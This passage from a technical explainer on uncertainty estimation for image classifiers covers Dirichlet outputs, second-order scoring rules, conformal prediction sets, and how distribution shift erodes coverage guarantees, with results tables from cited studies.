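Detection thresholds also have sampling error. If a threshold rejects 5% of 1,000 familiar inputs, the standard error of its false-alarm rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) checked a formula of this kind on image classifiers in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They used 5,000 distorted images to set a threshold that accepted the 80% with the largest logit gaps, then applied it to 5,000 more images with the same distortions. The share accepted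 averaged 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, close to the predicted 0.8.

The share of misclassified images that passed the threshold ranged from 11% to 77%, depending on the run and the distortion. Even a well-measured acceptance rate can't be used to infer how many errors or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs pass the threshold.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

Methods with second-order uncertainty can distinguish the two photographs from the start of this section. The networks in an ensemble, or the sampled versions of one network in Monte Carlo dropout, might all give 70% for the first photograph but range from 45% to 95% for the second, still averaging 70%. In the 2019 comparison, disagreement among the networks limited the rise in the ensemble's calibration error on distorted images.

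A single network can also output a spread directly. Instead of K probabilities, it outputs K positive numbers m₁, …, m_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. With M as the total of these numbers, class k has an average probability of mₖ/M and a variance of

(mₖ/M)(1 − mₖ/M) / (M + 1)

With two classes, the numbers 7 and 3 give 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, while 700 and 300 give 70% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. M acts like a count of relevant examples. The hard part is training a network to output the right M.

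Estimates of epistemic uncertainty should rise when there is less training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, using between 1 and 5,000 training images per class. The methods did become less confident with fewer images, but most were still badly calibrated on test images after training on small sets. An ensemble was among the best calibrated.

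The weight-gradient score of Oberdiek and colleagues had the worst calibration and detected OOD images poorly. Valdenegro-Toro concludes that gradient methods do not estimate epistemic uncertainty correctly. The experiment converted gradient sizes to probabilities by rescaling them to between 0 and 1 and subtracting them from 1, and the calibration result depends partly on this conversion. The experiment also did not include input gradients.

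### Why labels do not reward honest uncertainty

Ordinary probabilities can be learned from labels because some losses, called strictly proper, are lowest in expectation when the forecaster states the true probability. For example, if an event has a 70% chance, stating exactly 70% gives the lowest expected negative log-likelihood. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no similar loss for second-order predictions.

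Suppose Anna is sure that a coin is fair, while Ben thinks that it has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. Both give heads a 50% probability on the next toss. The loss can depend only on the stated distribution and the observed result, so any given statement has the same expected loss for Anna as for Ben. If Anna's honest statement has the lowest expected loss for her, Ben would also do best to state Anna's belief instead of his own.

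Bengs and colleagues prove theorems for two kinds of loss, one favouring concentrated distributions and the other favouring spread-out ones, and note that these don't cover every possible loss. The coin argument is more general, but it rules out only losses that make honesty the single best choice. A loss that scores only the average probability doesn't penalise honesty, but it is unaffected by the spread.

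Losses used in practice have one part that favours concentration and another that opposes it. Suppose a network states a distribution over the probability p of a label y, which is 0 or 1. If p̄ is the mean of that distribution, the average squared error is

(p̄ − y)² + Var(p)

Any spread increases this loss, so minimising it alone leads to a single probability with no spread. To prevent this, researchers add a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. If the network can output a distribution of any shape, the one that minimises the total is approximately normal with a variance of λ/2, unless its mean is close to 0 or 1. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points with λ = 0.02 and 1 percentage point with λ = 0.0002. It depends on the developer's choice of λ and is the same whether the network was trained on ten relevant examples or a million.

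Bengs and colleagues explain that checking a second-order prediction would require observed probabilities, but the training data contain only labels. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which affects the answer. For example, after three right answers in a row, a uniform prior gives an expected accuracy of 80%, while a prior equivalent to having already seen ten right answers and ten wrong ones gives 56%. With enough relevant data the two estimates converge, but on an unfamiliar input the prior determines most of the error bar.

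Researchers are still debating how to evaluate such predictions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a paper on calibrating second-order classifiers, cites a position paper from the same year that describes current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty as "fundamentally incomplete" in its title.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither a prior nor a probability model of the weights. Instead of a single class, it returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, describe the usual procedure:

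1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when class y fits input x less well, such as 1 minus the probability of y.
2. Compute the score of the true class for n labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.96, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 4%. For the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for horse, the set contains cat and dog.

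The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. With 99 labelled examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The score of the new example's true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, and the class is in the set if that rank is 90 or lower. This happens with probability 90%, however inaccurate the classifier is. Without ties, coverage (the probability that the set contains the true class) is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled examples.

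This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

A poor score makes the sets less useful without breaking the guarantee. In the running example, with 450 of 500 calibration answers right, a target of 90% gives k = 451. The 451st smallest score belongs to a wrong answer, so every set contains both classes. A target of 85% gives k = 426, and every set contains only the predicted class, which is right 90% of the time. At either target, all inputs get sets of the same size because the logit gap does not distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

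### Using the three scores in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use temperature-scaled probabilities directly. Changing T changes the scores, but step 3 then sets a new threshold to match, so the coverage stays about the same. Dabah and Tirer confirmed this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using separate examples to fit the temperature and the threshold. Average coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target with and without scaling.

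The size of the sets did change for some scores. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score a class by adding up the probabilities from the most likely class down to that one, which is meant to make coverage more even across inputs. The table gives results for two networks. The class gap is the average distance from 90% coverage among the 5% of classes furthest from it.

| Data and score | Labels per set, unscaled | Labels per set, scaled | Class gap, unscaled | Class gap, scaled |
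|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 1 − probability | 1.62 | 1.57 | 13.9 points | 12.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 5.31 | 9.14 | 12.6 points | 9.0 points |
| ImageNet, 1 − probability | 1.95 | 1.92 | 23.1 points | 23.9 points |
| ImageNet, APS | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 points | 13.8 points |

Calibration therefore made the APS sets much larger, though coverage became more even across classes. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found that scaling usually changed coverage by less than 1 point and did not always make the sets smaller. The effect depended on whether the fitted temperature sharpened or softened the probabilities.

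Input gradients and reconstruction error have one value per input instead of one per class, so they are better suited to deciding whether to accept or reject an input. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, a detector with 1,000 familiar calibration inputs can reject new inputs that score above the 951st smallest calibration score. This is almost the same as the percentile threshold used for autoencoders, and it limits only false alarms. Alternatively, dividing every class's score by the reconstruction error produces larger prediction sets for inputs with larger reconstruction errors. The guarantee holds for any such formula fixed in advance, but the sets become more informative only if the added score helps predict the classifier's errors.

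### Coverage is an average

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target even if all their errors fall on the same kind of input. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, imagine a classifier that has memorised 90% of the inputs it will meet and fails on the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage while missing the correct label on every input it has not memorised. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups.

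A small prediction set is not a reliable sign that the input resembles the training data. Many ReLU networks approach 100% confidence on inputs far from that data. If the score for each class is 1 minus its predicted probability, such an input usually gets a set with just one class, just as a very easy, familiar input does.

Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or prediction sets too large to be useful. Developers can, however, achieve coverage for groups chosen in advance. For example, they can set a separate threshold for each class if every class has enough labelled examples and new inputs come from the same source as those examples.

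### What shift does to coverage

With a coverage target of 85%, the sets in the running example contain only the predicted class, whether the image is sharp or blurred. They include the correct label for 90% of sharp images but only 70% of blurred ones.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two. In the example, this distance is 20 points when measured on the scores of the true class, which equals the loss of coverage. But computing it requires labels for the blurred images.

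Correia and Louizos also derive a bound on the coverage loss, averaged over all target levels, that needs only unlabelled new inputs. It relies on the true class's score lying between the lowest and highest scores of all classes. In the running example, these are 0.018 and 0.982 on every image, sharp or blurred, so the range can't be used to tell whether any answer is right. They acknowledge that the bounds can be loose, and mainly use them to weight the old examples in a way that should reduce the loss.

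Other corrections rely on knowing more about the shift. Importance weighting restores exact coverage if the weights are known exactly, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that approximate weights give only approximate coverage. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) enlarges the prediction sets to allow for local and global changes to the data, which protects only against shifts within the assumed size.

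Siahkali and colleagues compared several ways of setting the threshold, aiming for 80% coverage. They distorted CIFAR images by adding noise and changing the brightness, contrast and position. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the coverage and then the average number of labels per set, which can be below 1 because some sets are empty.

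| How the threshold was set | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, distorted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled old images | 51.5%, 0.86 | 66.6%, 4.95 | 66.2%, 0.89 |
| New images, classifier's answers as labels | 49.5%, 0.80 | 33.2%, 0.80 | 62.5%, 0.80 |
| New images, random labels where uncertain | 90.9%, 3.84 | 91.5%, 22.08 | 91.8%, 2.32 |
| Reconstruction error (WQLCP) | 95.1%, 5.02 | 97.9%, 43.26 | 97.9%, 3.80 |
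| Labelled new images | 79.8%, 2.34 | 80.5%, 10.34 | 80.1%, 1.35 |

With the old threshold, coverage was well below 80% even on CIFAR-10.1, which has no artificial distortion. Treating the classifier's own answers as true labels did no better, because the resulting sets contain at most one class, so their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues' method replaces these answers with random classes where the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. Its coverage exceeded the target in all three columns, but was only 52.5% on heavily distorted handwritten digits.

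Alijani and Najjaran (2025) introduced the reconstruction-error method in *WQLCP* and reported that it maintained coverage with smaller sets than other methods on variants of ImageNet. In the later test, its coverage exceeded the target on all three datasets, but its sets were the largest. On distorted CIFAR-100 they contained 43 of the 100 classes, compared with about ten when labelled new images were used. The researchers in that test designed their own autoencoder, which may account for part of the difference.

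The method's result also depends on the arbitrary units of the reconstruction error. The method multiplies every class probability by a high percentile of the new images' reconstruction errors, or by 1 if the percentile is below 1, and a larger multiplier lets more classes into the set. Suppose the error at that percentile comes from a CIFAR image whose copy is off by 0.1 at all 3,072 values. The multiplier is 30.7 if the squared errors are summed, but 1 if they are averaged, because their mean is 0.01.

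The method also weights each old example by its own reconstruction error divided by the new input's error. The new input's error is the same for every old example, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. These weights therefore do not change with the shift.

Changing the threshold cannot improve a score's ranking of the classes. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the random-label method to have exactly 80% coverage, its prediction sets were almost the same size as those calibrated on labelled new images using the same score. But finding this adjustment also required labels for the new images.

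### Labels for every class

After a distribution shift, prediction sets can have good average coverage and still nearly always miss some classes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, with a coverage target of 90%. They set thresholds on data from before the shift, using either one threshold for all classes or one per class.

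| Shift | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, own threshold | Labels per set, one and own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
| Clip art to real images | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Sketches to real images | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |
| Human actions, new dataset | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |

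After the change from clip art to real images, average coverage was well above the target, but the prediction sets for one class omitted the correct label four times out of five. Separate thresholds helped a lot in that case but hardly at all for human actions. Han and colleagues prove that if the shift can take any form, unlabelled new inputs cannot determine the right thresholds. A method that must work for every possible labelling of those inputs has to return larger sets than some labellings require.

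Labelled new examples solve this problem, but the number needed grows with the number of classes. A finite threshold is safe only if at least one of a class's m scores reaches the level that covers 90% of that class. The probability that none does is 0.9ᵐ. Han and colleagues wanted to cover all 60 classes in one dataset with 95% confidence, and their method requires this probability to be at most 0.05/120 for each class. That takes 74 labelled examples per class, or 4,440 in total. With 79 per class, the sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds fitted to the same new labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large, although ordinary thresholds have no such joint guarantee.

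Zhou and colleagues instead use some of the new labels to train a small auxiliary model that predicts whether the original classifier's answer is right. Its inputs can include the classifier's confidence, distance from the training data and OOD scores. They use the remaining labels to set the conformal threshold, which guarantees average coverage even if the auxiliary model is poor. A good auxiliary model can also enlarge the prediction sets for inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. The coverage guarantee, too, applies only while new inputs come from the same source as the labels.
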